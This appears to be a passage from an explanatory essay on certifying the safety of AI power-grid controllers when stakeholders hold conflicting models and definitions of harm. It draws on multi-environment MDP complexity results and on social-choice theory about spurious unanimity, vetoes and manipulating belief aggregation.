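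With equal weights, the best policy for the mixture is right 2/3 of the time, the same as under the every-model test. Bordais and Raskin used the same minimax argument as for lotteries to prove that the highest probability of success policies can guarantee in every model equals the highest they can achieve in a mixture with the least favourable weights. A computer can therefore estimate the highest probability achievable under the every-model test by solving mixtures with many different weights.

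Extra draws help only if the policy has memory. A policy that can use only the latest card is still right just 2/3 of the time. One that counts the cards and guesses the majority is right 74% of the time after three draws and 86% after nine. Raskin and Sankur's formula gives 125 draws for a policy to be right 99.9% of the time in both models. The number grows as the models' predictions get closer. If they differed by 1 percentage point instead of 33, it would be about 138,000.

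Sometimes a single observation rules out a model. If every useful observation is of this kind, the policy only needs to store a list of the models that remain possible. With three models there are at most seven such lists, but the maximum roughly doubles with each extra model. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) constructs cases in which 20 models require at least 1,024 memory settings and 40 models require more than a million.

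### When probing causes harm

Gathering evidence can itself cause harm. For example, the only way to find out whether a cable is weak may be to put a heavy load on it. Suppose each draw in the card game, instead of being harmless, has a 1% chance of causing harm, and the player can draw as often as she likes. Her best strategy is to keep drawing until one type leads by four and then guess that type, which causes harm about 15% of the time in both models. If she knew which model was right, she could guess immediately and cause no harm. If the threshold is a 10% chance of harm, each model therefore has a perfectly safe policy, but no policy passes in both.

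The parties may also disagree about how dangerous a probe is. Under the every-model test, a party that considers a probe too dangerous can block every policy that relies on it.

A probe can also make recovery impossible. Raskin and Sankur's algorithm for two models avoids this when a policy must be certain to reach a goal, such as restoring power to every town. It works in three steps:

1. Find the states from which a policy could still be certain of reaching the goal in each model. If an observation has already revealed the right model, only that model matters.
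2. Remove every action that could lead to any other state.
3. Check whether the remaining actions are enough to reach the goal with certainty in each model.

If they are, the controller can alternate between a plan for the first model and a plan for the second, and it will eventually reach the goal whichever model is right. The second step rules out any experiment, however informative, that could leave the grid beyond recovery in either model.

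### How the difficulty grows

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory they need in the worst case. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but they are at least as hard as every problem in NP. The known methods for solving them can take exponential time.

The difficulty also depends on the objective. A reachability objective requires the system to enter a target state eventually, and a safety objective requires it never to enter a forbidden one. Parity and Rabin objectives cover behaviour that continues forever. A parity objective assigns a number to every state, and the system succeeds if the highest number that keeps recurring is even. Parity objectives can express rules such as "every outage is eventually followed by a repair". A Rabin objective lists pairs of sets of states.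 The system succeeds if, for at least one pair, it eventually stays inside one set and keeps returning to a smaller set within it.

The difficulty also depends on how certain success must be. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a standard deck of 52 cards. If one card is missing, a player can draw and replace cards until she has seen the other 51, which takes about 230 draws on average. She can then name the missing card and be right with probability 1, which is called almost-sure success. If the deck has a duplicate card instead, she can never be certain which one it is, but she can get as close to certainty as she likes by drawing more cards. This is called limit-sure success. A third kind of problem requires only that the probability of success be at least a given value.

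The table also includes results from two other papers. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) extends the work on almost-sure success to Rabin objectives. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that see only part of the state and run for a fixed number of steps.

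| Objective | Models | Worst-case difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety or parity, almost-sure or limit-sure | 2 | polynomial time | Raskin and Sankur |
| Reachability or safety with a given probability | 2 | NP-hard | Raskin and Sankur |
| Reachability, almost-sure | any number | PSPACE-complete | van der Vegt and colleagues |
| Rabin, almost-sure | any number | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time if the number of models is fixed | Suilen and colleagues |
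| Parity, limit-sure | any number | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time if the number of models is fixed | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Parity with a given probability, approximately | any number | double-exponential memory | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| The same, with a newer method | any number | exponential memory, or polynomial if the probabilities are in unary (tally marks) | Bordais and Raskin |
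| Total reward over a fixed number of steps, state partly hidden | any number | PSPACE-complete | Brice and colleagues |

*The controller sees the whole state in every row but the last.*

A limit on the probability of harm is a condition of the third kind, so the search can be NP-hard with only two parties. Switching to the mixture test doesn't avoid this. Bordais and Raskin showed that even approximating the best result for a mixture of two models takes more than polynomial time, unless P = NP. The search gets much harder when the parties go from one model to two, whichever test they use.

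Even a consensus model loses its advantage if the controller can't see the whole state, and no real controller can see the condition of every cable. When the state is partly hidden, searching for a policy over a fixed number of steps is already PSPACE-complete with one model. Brice and colleagues proved that it stays PSPACE-complete with any number of models. They also showed that with n models, some lottery over at most n deterministic policies is as good as any other policy, so three parties never need a lottery over more than three. Without a time limit, no algorithm can reliably approximate the best probability of success when the state is partly hidden.

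Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that finding a policy that passes can be PSPACE-hard even if the parties agree on how the system behaves and disagree only about which reading the controller receives in each state. They also found that limiting a controller's memory, which makes a policy easier to check, can make it harder to find. A controller with too little memory cannot coordinate its random choices at different times, and a policy may need that coordination to work in every model.

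### Run times

Van der Vegt and colleagues tested a prototype on problems that require almost-sure success. The prototype took 0.8 seconds to show that no policy would work for 20 models with 42 states, 8.3 seconds for 24 models with 50 states, and 348 seconds for 32 models with 66 states. An older method for partially observed problems took 576 seconds on the first problem and ran out of memory on the other two.

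A handful of parties can also slow the search. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2025) is motivated by cases such as experts disagreeing about how to protect an endangered bird. In one benchmark, a robot has to collect the good rocks on a grid, and the models differ on which rocks are good. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock, finding a single policy for two models took 2.1 times as long as solving the two models separately. For three models it took 18 times as long, and for four, 65 times. But the single policy's worst result was close to the results of policies designed for individual models, and far better than the worst result from a policy designed for the wrong model.

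Brice and colleagues' faster method solved a version with 35 models and 574 states in 784 seconds, but only over five steps. The number of steps affected the time most. A navigation problem with two models and 48 states took 0.02 seconds over two steps and 914 seconds over six. The longest problem they solved had seven steps, whereas a grid controller that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year.

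These methods look for the best possible policy, but the parties need only one that passes. An AI system could propose a policy that isn't guaranteed to be the best, and the parties could then check it. If the AI system fails to find a policy that passes, one may still exist. Proving that none exists would require finding weights for which even the best mixture policy exceeds the threshold.

### What cheaper proofs change

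Writing formal proofs has become much easier. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. An earlier project to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

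These proofs are about what programs do. For example, the proofs for one library, written for RISC-V chips, show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each program's code is available in full, and the rules of the programming language and the chip determine what it does. A proof about blackouts also needs assumptions about frost, old cables and how people respond, and it cannot show that those assumptions are true. A grid controller could run without memory errors and still cut off a hospital if the policy it correctly follows is a bad one.

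A software proof would still help the parties check that the installed program follows the approved policy. The same proof would work for every party because it does not depend on their models of the grid.

Cheaper proofs about the grid would also weaken the cost argument for a consensus model. If a certificate costs £5m and there are three parties, the every-model test costs £10m more than the consensus test. If the price fell to £50,000, the difference would be £100,000, which is tiny compared with the £40m a year that the region gives up by choosing P over Q. People would still have to audit three models instead of one, and P would not save any more money than before.

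## When the parties also disagree about what counts as harm

In the tests so far, the parties share one safety specification. If each party uses its own, they can all approve a policy that they all expect to hurt someone.

Suppose A and B are now two regions on either side of a border, and one AI controller runs both grids. A severe storm is coming. Under policy T, the storm will cut the power on whichever side it hits. Each region is 99.9% sure that the storm will hit the other side. Each defines harm as a deadly blackout on its own side and accepts up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one.

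| | Blackout on A's side | Blackout on B's side | Blackout on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| B's model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |

If each region uses its own model to check only for harm as it defines it, each finds a probability of 0.1% and approves T, even though both are certain that T will black out one side. T also wrongly passes the mixture test if each party's figure covers only harm to itself, because with equal weights the average is ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.001 = 0.001.

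### Checking every definition in every model

Let p_jk be the probability, in party j's model, of harm as party k defines it, and let ε_k be party k's threshold. The verifier can require

p_jk ≤ ε_k for every j and k

T then fails, because A's model gives a 99.9% probability of harm as B defines it.

When every party's model checks the harm to every party, a policy that passes keeps each party's risk within that party's own threshold, provided at least one model is right about the policy. If each party checks only its own harm, a party has this guarantee only when its own model is right. Even with the full set of checks, the probability that at least one party is harmed can be as high as the sum of the thresholds. If three parties each accept harm in 10 years out of 10,000, at least one of them could be harmed in up to 30 of those years.

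With n parties, the verifier needs n² certificates, or 9 for three parties and 100 for ten. Each party's definition of harm must also be translated into every model, just as a shared definition must.

The verifier can sometimes avoid most of this work by combining the definitions. It counts an outcome as harm if at least one party does, and checks in each model that the total probability of harm is no higher than the lowest threshold. A policy that passes these n checks must also pass all n² separate ones, but the combined check is stricter, so a policy that fails it might still pass the separate ones.

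Under either version, a party that defines harm very broadly, for example by counting every flicker of the lights, can block almost any policy, so the parties still have to negotiate which definitions to allow.

### Different thresholds

The parties may instead agree on what harm is but accept different amounts of it. In the original grid example, A, B and C predict harm in 12, 3 and 3 of every 10,000 years under policy R. Suppose they accept at most 15, 10 and 5 such years. Each prediction is within that party's limit, but if A's model is right, R will cause more than twice as much harm as C agreed to.

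Checking every threshold in every model prevents this by requiring the highest prediction to be no higher than the lowest threshold. R fails because its highest prediction is 12 and the lowest threshold is 5. P, for which C predicts 9, also fails, as do Q and S. The region is left with manual operation, which is more dangerous than R in every model.

Different thresholds are still less dangerous than different definitions. If every party accepts a policy based on its own predictions, the party with the lowest threshold must have predicted a risk low enough for everyone. Here that party is C, and if her prediction of 3 is right, R meets everyone's threshold. In the storm example, no single prediction could satisfy both regions.

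### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose another policy, U, would keep a reserve line running so that neither region loses power. U costs £20m, which the regions would split equally, while a blackout costs the region it hits £1bn. A expects to lose £1m under T, so A prefers T to paying £10m for U. B does the same calculation and also prefers T. The regions agree on T, which is certain to cost them £1bn in total, when U would have cost them £20m.

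*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The regions want opposite outcomes and expect opposite outcomes, so their disagreements cancel out. If they agreed about the storm's path, one of them would insist on U.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away a backward way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to their traditions. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if they all agree, and they do. Mongin argued that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it, because the organisation can rely only on the people's reasons, and those contradict each other. The bridge might still be a good idea,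 but somebody would have to work out which group is right. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin also applied the argument to cases where nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditions and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the loss of the traditions and regret the comfort, sentimentalists feel the opposite, and both groups support the bridge on balance. Mongin did not think this agreement should bind anyone either. That is harder to accept, because both groups would get exactly what they expect, as people do in many ordinary compromises. In the storm example, one of the regions is certain to be disappointed.

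### Why society has to ignore someone

Under the Pareto principle, society should respect every unanimous preference. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that this principle causes problems when people's beliefs differ, and Mongin proved further versions of the result in the 1990s. Their theorems assume that each person maximises expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, and that society does the same with a single set of probabilities. They also assume that people's tastes are diverse. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, states this condition as each person caring about some choice to which everyone else is indifferent. When these conditions hold and beliefs differ, a society that follows the Pareto principle has to ignore someone.

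To see why, suppose that in the storm example each region could protect its own side by burying its power lines, and that both regions are risk-neutral. A is indifferent to burying its lines for £1m, because that equals its expected loss. B does not care how A spends its money, so neither region has a preference and society must be indifferent too. If society gives A's interests any weight, it can be indifferent only if it puts the chance of the storm hitting A's side at 0.1%. The same argument about B's lines puts the chance of the storm hitting B's side at 0.1%. But the storm is certain to hit one side or the other, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Society can escape the contradiction only by giving one region's interests no weight.

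According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle and keeping expected utility. A verifier only accepts or rejects policies, so the theorems do not apply to it directly, but designing one involves a similar choice. If it uses one consensus model or one mixture and counts harm to everyone, it will sometimes reject a policy that all the parties prefer. It would correctly reject T, for example.

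### Parties with ranges of beliefs

Some parties may have a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. Such a party prefers one option to another only if the option does at least as well for every probability in the range. As Nakamura recounts, Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that ranges reduce the conflict but do not remove it. Under the Pareto principle, society may use only beliefs that lie within the range of every person whose interests count. If A thinks the chance of a storm on A's side is between 5% and 30%, and B thinks it is between 20% and 60%, society can use only beliefs between 20% and 30%. If the ranges do not overlap, society has to ignore someone's interests.

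A society with a wider range than A's would be undecided about some choice that A is sure about and B is indifferent to. The every-model test leaves such choices undecided because it keeps every party's model, including those the other parties reject. It therefore conflicts with the full Pareto principle.

Nakamura's own theorem covers people who find some beliefs more plausible than others. They accept an option that does somewhat worse under an implausible belief, and they accept a larger shortfall the less plausible the belief is. Society then has to ignore someone unless there is a belief that everyone considers most plausible. If A's most plausible figure is 25% and B's is 26%, society again has to ignore one of them, even if both take every figure from 20% to 30% seriously.

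Spurious unanimity can arise even among people with identical ranges, as Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, demonstrate. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, which is worth 0 to each of them, with a reform. In one possible state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann is between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann expects

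0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10

from the reform, and at 20%, Bob expects the same. Neither is therefore willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform.

Kurata and Nakamura study a principle that requires society to withhold any judgement that Ann and Bob both withhold. But the reform's values to Ann and Bob add up to −40 in either state, so a society that weighs their interests equally should prefer the status quo whatever it believes about the state. Kurata and Nakamura proved that when tastes are diverse, the principle forces society to ignore everyone's tastes except one person's, unless the people society counts all hold the same single belief.

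A rule that approves a policy unless a party can show that the fallback is at least as good would have the same flaw. Neither Ann nor Bob would object to the reform, because each could rely on the end of the range that favours them. Agreeing on a set of models therefore does not protect the parties if each can choose a different model from it.

### Which agreements should count

Several economists have tried to apply the Pareto principle only to genuine agreements, not spurious ones. Danan and colleagues examined a rule that respects unanimity only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. Under this restriction, if each person and society as a whole assign a single probability to each event, society's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members'. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler had already derived averaged beliefs in 2004 by respecting unanimity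 only when people agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. Both results support the mixture test, provided that the verifier applies each definition of harm to the whole mixture. With equal weights, T then has a 50% chance of blacking out each side, so it fails.

When people hold ranges of probabilities and society must respect unanimity only where tastes agree, society may use any beliefs that are averages of its members' beliefs. This allows both the every-model test and the mixture, but it also lets society ignore most of what someone believes. For example, if Ann puts the probability of an event between 60% and 80% and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%, society could use 80% alone. Kurata and Nakamura add a condition that rules this out. For every combination of one belief from each person, society's set must include some average of those beliefs. In this example, society must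 include at least one figure between 30% and 60%.

Mongin pointed out that even people with the same tastes and the same probabilities can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose that one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep its colour secret. Someone who draws white thinks there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would have to draw white too. If both draw white, both say 10%, and so does any weighted average of their figures. But two white balls were drawn, so the number is certainly even, and an observer who hears both answers can work this out. If an even number meant a blackout, the mixture and every-model tests would both put the risk at 10% when the blackout was certain. As with the two separately discovered faults, the remedy is for the parties to compare what they know before the verifier runs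 any test.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) allows tastes to differ but rules out agreements that depend on contradictory beliefs. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both be better off. If Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 in a year and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, they may both want to bet on it, but they cannot both be right. Under no-betting Pareto, everyone must prefer the new option given their own beliefs, and some single belief must exist under which they would all prefer it. T fails because no single belief about the storm's path would lead both regions to choose it over U.

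This is closest to the consensus test, because one model has to satisfy everybody, although nobody has to believe it. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical financial regulator that asks the parties to a deal for one belief under which none of them loses, without asking what they believe. A safety verifier that did this would let a developer write whichever model made the harm look smallest.

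A series of acceptable deals can also add up to a bet. Gayer and colleagues give an example in which a probability between 33% and 40% for some event justifies one deal, and a probability between 60% and 67% justifies the next, but no probability justifies the overall change. An AI controller updated many times, with each version compared only with the one before, could reach a policy like T in this way.

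Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, unanimity Pareto, which requires that every person gain under every person's beliefs. For n people, this takes n² comparisons, and it supports applying the every-model test to every party's definition of harm. They also argue from good faith that if Ann trusts her own beliefs, she must think Bill is making a mistake by betting against her, so she would be taking advantage of him.

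Unanimity Pareto can be paternalistic. In another example from the paper, Ada wants to work 16 hours a day for three years on a company that she is 90% sure will succeed. An investor, Babbage, puts the chance at 30%. He would invest at those odds, but he thinks Ada would be foolish to give up so much time. No-betting Pareto allows the deal, because both would want it if they shared Ada's beliefs, while unanimity Pareto does not. Ada should arguably be free to risk her own time, but a region that accepts T risks its residents' lives, so there is a better case for considering what other models predict for them.

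The next table applies these ideas to the parties' limits on harm.

| What the verifier requires | Storm policy T | R, with limits of 15, 10 and 5 | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's limit holds in its own model | pass | pass | none |
| Every limit holds in at least one shared model | fail | pass | consensus |
| Every limit holds in the equal-weight average | fail | fail | mixture |
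| Every limit holds in every model | fail | fail | every-model |

The economists' criteria compare two options and don't use fixed limits. Under unanimity Pareto, R is better than manual operation, because every party wants less harm and every model predicts less harm under R. This supports comparing a policy with the fallback when no policy meets all the limits.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs*, avoid deciding whose belief is correct. They call an outcome belief-neutral inefficient if, under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues describe two people who bet $100 on what is inside a pillow, each 90% sure of being right. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and they share the $50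 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, although the bet is certain to leave them $50 poorer in total.

T is inefficient in the same sense. Let q be the probability that the storm hits A's side. Under T, A expects to lose £1bn × q, and B expects to lose £1bn × (1 − q). For every q between the two regions' beliefs, both would be better off if they chose U and divided the £20m in the same proportions. The criterion supports the every-model test because it gives a verdict only if that verdict holds for all the parties' beliefs and every average of them. It leaves other cases undecided, whereas not deciding about a grid controller leaves the fallback in place.

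All these repairs require separating tastes from beliefs, which can be difficult. Gayer and colleagues note that a person might prefer apples because she thinks they are healthier, which is a belief. Safety specifications can also contain hidden beliefs, such as the earlier assumption that a six-hour hospital power cut kills people. If the parties disagree about that, they should define harm as deaths and move the dispute into their world models, where evidence can bear on it.

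### Letting each party judge by its own beliefs

A theorem by Critch and Russell supports per-stakeholder models. It applies when the parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. To follow such a policy, an AI system must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own model and give more priority over time to whichever party better predicted the system's observations.

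With two parties, the system chooses the action that maximises

w_A L_A V_A + w_B L_B V_B

Here w_A is A's starting weight, L_A is the probability that A's model assigned to what the system has observed so far, and V_A is how good A expects the result to be by A's own standards. The terms for B are defined the same way. The proof uses the mixture in which a hidden draw selects one party's model, but the draw now also selects that party's values. A party whose model predicts well therefore gains influence over the system's goals as well as its forecasts.

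Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

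Both prefer this plan, although neither cares about the colour. A robot that follows the theorem can give each of them an expected value of 27, which a robot with fixed priorities cannot do. If the robot starts with equal priorities and sees a red cake, Alice's priority becomes nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake.

A verifier that refuses such plans may lead the parties to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell worry that countries unable to agree on a shared AI system will build rival ones and race each other, which would leave less time to make any of them safe. A shared system is more attractive if each country, judging by its own beliefs, expects it to do well.

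But the cake has only one colour, so either Alice or Bob will get nothing. If they held the same belief about the colour, whatever it was, their expected values would add up to 30 under the plan, compared with 40 from splitting the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the plan works only if both remain willing to honour it after seeing the result.

A party whose prediction is wrong could lose much more than it would in the cake example. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and the storm hits B's side, as A predicted. A's model gave this a probability of 99.9% and B's gave it 0.1%, so the system now gives A's interests 999 times the weight of B's. B therefore loses almost all its influence over how the controller restores its electricity just when the electricity goes out.

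Pareto optimality does not protect B from this. As Critch points out, a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto-optimal, and the condition does not ensure that each party does better than it would without an agreement.

The regions can benefit from their different beliefs without risking a blackout. They could choose U and agree that whichever region the storm hits pays the full £20m. Each region is 99.9% sure that the other will pay, so each expects a cost of £20,000, compared with an expected loss of £1m under T. Both therefore prefer this deal to T. The deal also passes the safety check in every model, under every definition of a blackout, because the reserve line keeps the power on wherever the storm goes.

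## Whom each test favours

The choice of test decides which policy the region gets, so the parties may fight over the test itself. In the original grid example, the region picks the approved policy that saves the most money, with these results:

| Test | Policy chosen | Yearly saving | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on A's or B's model | Q | £50m | 1 | 2 | 40 |
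| Consensus on C's model | S | £60m | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Linear mixture, equal weights | R | £40m | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Logarithmic mixture, equal weights | Q | £50m | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Every-model | P | £10m | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing approved | manual operation | none | 20 | 20 | 20 |

*The last three columns show years with harm per 10,000 years.*

The every-model test gives nobody their favourite. Judging by harm alone, A and B would choose Q and C would choose S.

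A consensus model favours whoever writes it. If C writes it, the region gets S, which A and B consider more dangerous than the human operators. A party can gain nearly as much by choosing the experts who write the model, or by contesting their work for longer than anyone else can afford. Suppose the company that sells the controller keeps a quarter of any saving. Getting Q approved instead of P is then worth £10m a year to the company, enough to hire many consultants. The households that C represents may have more at stake in total, but no single household has enough to justify hiring an expert.

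A linear mixture favours parties with large weights. At very low thresholds it also favours anyone who predicts a high risk, because a high prediction can push the average over the threshold even with a small weight. Parties who predict a low risk can't pull the average down to the same extent, because no prediction can go below zero. If A and B both cut their predictions for Q to zero, the equal-weight average would fall only from 14.3 to 13.3.

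A logarithmic mixture favours anyone who predicts almost no risk, since a single prediction of zero makes the pooled risk zero and forces approval. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents this veto as a protection, because each member of a group can rule out an outcome it detests. The veto protects members if the pooled probabilities determine what the group does, but in a safety test those probabilities only predict harm.

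The every-model test favours the party most alarmed about a policy. It also favours anyone content with manual operation, such as control-room staff or a factory with its own generators. A refusal harms people who suffer from the present blackouts, such as patients who use ventilators at home.

### The case for a veto

*The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), defends unanimity as a protection for minorities. Under majority rule, the majority can impose losses on everyone else without compensating them. Under unanimity, anyone can block a decision that would do this. People who do not know which side of future disputes they will be on therefore have a reason to want a veto. On the grid, A and B could outvote C and install Q, even though C expects harm in 40 of every 10,000 years under Q.

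Buchanan and Tullock do not think a veto would block worthwhile changes if people can pay one another and bargaining costs nothing. If A and B gain more from Q than C loses, they can offer C enough to agree.

But bargaining has drawbacks, and a veto makes them worse. C predicts 9 years with harm for P and considers P safe enough. It could still claim to predict 11, and offer to "correct" its model once the region has built it a new road. If the region refuses, everyone, including C, is left with manual operation, but C may expect the others to give in first.

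In the next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why such hold-outs are tempting. When a decision needs everyone's consent, each person's consent is worth the whole gain to the group, so each has a reason to conceal what they would really accept. P saves £10m a year, but A, B and C could each demand all of it, for a total of £30m. Adding more parties makes agreement harder. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock accept that people may rationally choose a less demanding rule for some decisions.

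One of their examples is a rule in some towns that lets 20% of the property owners in an area block an exception to the zoning plan. A single stubborn owner who can't count on others to join the protest has a reason to accept a fair offer. A verifier could require two objectors by comparing the second-highest prediction with the threshold. With ten parties, this would weaken hold-outs and still stop a policy that two parties consider too dangerous. With three parties, the second-highest prediction is the middle one, so Q would pass despite C's objection. In either case, a party that was right but objected alone could no longer block the policy.

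### The case against it

Buchanan and Tullock illustrate compensation with a factory whose chimney pours smoke over nearby homes. They suggest that everyone could agree to tax the homeowners to help the factory's owners pay for cleaner equipment, so the people suffering from the smoke would pay to stop it. Under the every-model test, people who suffer from blackouts under manual operation would likewise have to buy the consent of anyone who threatened to block P.

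*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) criticises the ideal of universal consent because doing nothing is also a policy, so when people disagree, somebody has to live with a decision they did not accept. A unanimity rule decides in favour of whoever likes the present arrangement. In Rae's example, it would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat instead of feeding someone else's sick child.

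Rae also doubts that large groups could ever avoid harming someone. If each of 1,000 citizens has an independent 1% chance of being harmed by a decision, at least one of them will almost certainly be harmed. The every-model test has a similar problem with false alarms. If each of 100 parties has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging a safe policy too dangerous, the policy has only a 37% chance of passing.

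*Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) compared a committee member's disappointment when a change she opposed is adopted with her disappointment when a change she wanted is rejected. If members are equally likely to favour or oppose each proposal, vote independently and mind both disappointments equally, majority rule serves them best. On a committee of five, a member gets her way 22 times in 32 under majority rule, compared with 17 times in 32 under unanimity. A member who minds unwanted changes more than rejected ones would have a reason to prefer a stricter rule.

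Whether a safety verifier should treat wrongful approval as worse than wrongful rejection depends on the alternative. If the only alternative to Q is manual operation, approving Q adds 20 years with harm per 10,000 if C is right, and rejecting it adds 19 if A is right. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so C's veto protects C from one danger by exposing everyone to another. If P is available, choosing Q over P adds 31 years with harm per 10,000 if C is right and prevents only 7 if A is right. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger when the region can fall back on something that everyone considers safe.

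### Misstating the risk

So far the parties' predictions have mostly been honest. Suppose B wants to stop R because a local firm would build P, and C wants S approved because C would receive most of the savings. B actually predicts 3 for R, and C predicts 2 for S. The next table shows what each would have to claim to get its way if the other parties stay honest.

| Test | B's claim to block R | C's claim to pass S |
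|---|---|---|
| Consensus on the middle figure | just above 10 | impossible |
| Linear mixture, equal weights | just above 15 | impossible |
| Logarithmic mixture, equal weights | about 28 | about 1.1 or less |
| Every-model | just above 10 | impossible |

*A's 12 already blocks R under the every-model test. The figure there is what B would need if A withdrew its objection.*

In the linear mixture, A's 12, C's 3 and a claim of 15 from B average exactly 10, and any higher claim from B blocks R. B must exaggerate more to block R in the logarithmic mixture, but there C can get S approved by roughly halving its true figure, even though A and B both predict 30.

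Under the every-model test, a party that wants approval can remove only its own objection. A could get R approved by claiming 10 instead of 12, but it would give up its own protection. Nothing A and B claim about Q can change C's prediction of 40, so anyone who wants Q approved has to persuade, pay or pressure C. Under the linear mixture, understatement has a small effect. If A and B share the remaining weight equally and both claim zero for Q, the highest weight for C at which Q still passes rises from about 0.22 to 0.25.

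Parties can also exaggerate because they sincerely want the group to adopt their own beliefs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a society whose planner averages the members' probabilities and uses the result to divide the society's wealth between possible futures. The members have the same tastes and attitude to risk. They know one another's beliefs, but the planner does not. In the main example, each member wants the average to equal her own belief. If Ann thinks one future has a 30% chance and Bob thinks it has a 60% chance, Ann reports 0%, Bob reports 100%, and the average is 50%. An observer who took these reports at face value would think that Ann and Bob were certain of opposite things.

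Chambers and colleagues showed that with two possible futures and n people, the average settles at the median of their true beliefs and the numbers 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. If a harm is so rare that everyone's true probability is below 1/n, this median is the highest of their beliefs. In the case of Q, A and B would report zero and C would report 120 years with harm per 10,000, giving an average of 40, which A and B cannot push lower. If all the parties behaved this way, the equal-weight mixture would give the same verdicts as the every-model test.

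### When only a dictator is safe from manipulation

Under a dictatorial rule, one party's report always decides the result, so nobody else can gain by lying. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, proved that only such a rule meets all of these conditions:

- It turns any set of individual probabilities into consistent group probabilities, and covers more than a single proposition and its negation.
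- If everyone reports the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- Nobody can ever move a group probability towards her own by misreporting.

The proof first shows that such a rule must pool event by event. Together with the second condition, this leaves only linear mixtures, which are easy to manipulate. For example, if A believes 6 while B and C report 3, the average is 4, and A can raise it to exactly 6 by claiming 12. The only way to prevent this is to give one party all the weight. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result for rules that share the logarithmic pool's updating property.

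A verifier can avoid the theorem by asking for a single number, the probability of harm under one policy. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that nobody can then bring the median closer to her own belief by lying. The same holds if the group uses the highest report, as the every-model test does. But their result does not cover a party that wants a particular verdict. B can block the policy by raising the median for R from 3 to just above 10, even though this moves the median further from B's own belief.

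The median also works badly for whole models. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's workforce, its output per worker and its total output. The median workforce is 26 million and the median output per worker is €106,000, which imply a total of €2,756bn, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900bn. Modellers could take medians for the first two and calculate the total from them, but then an expert could shift the total by misstating the workforce. A grid model that experts assemble from median failure rates has the same weakness, because a party that cares about the final harm figure can shift it by misstating one component's failure rate.

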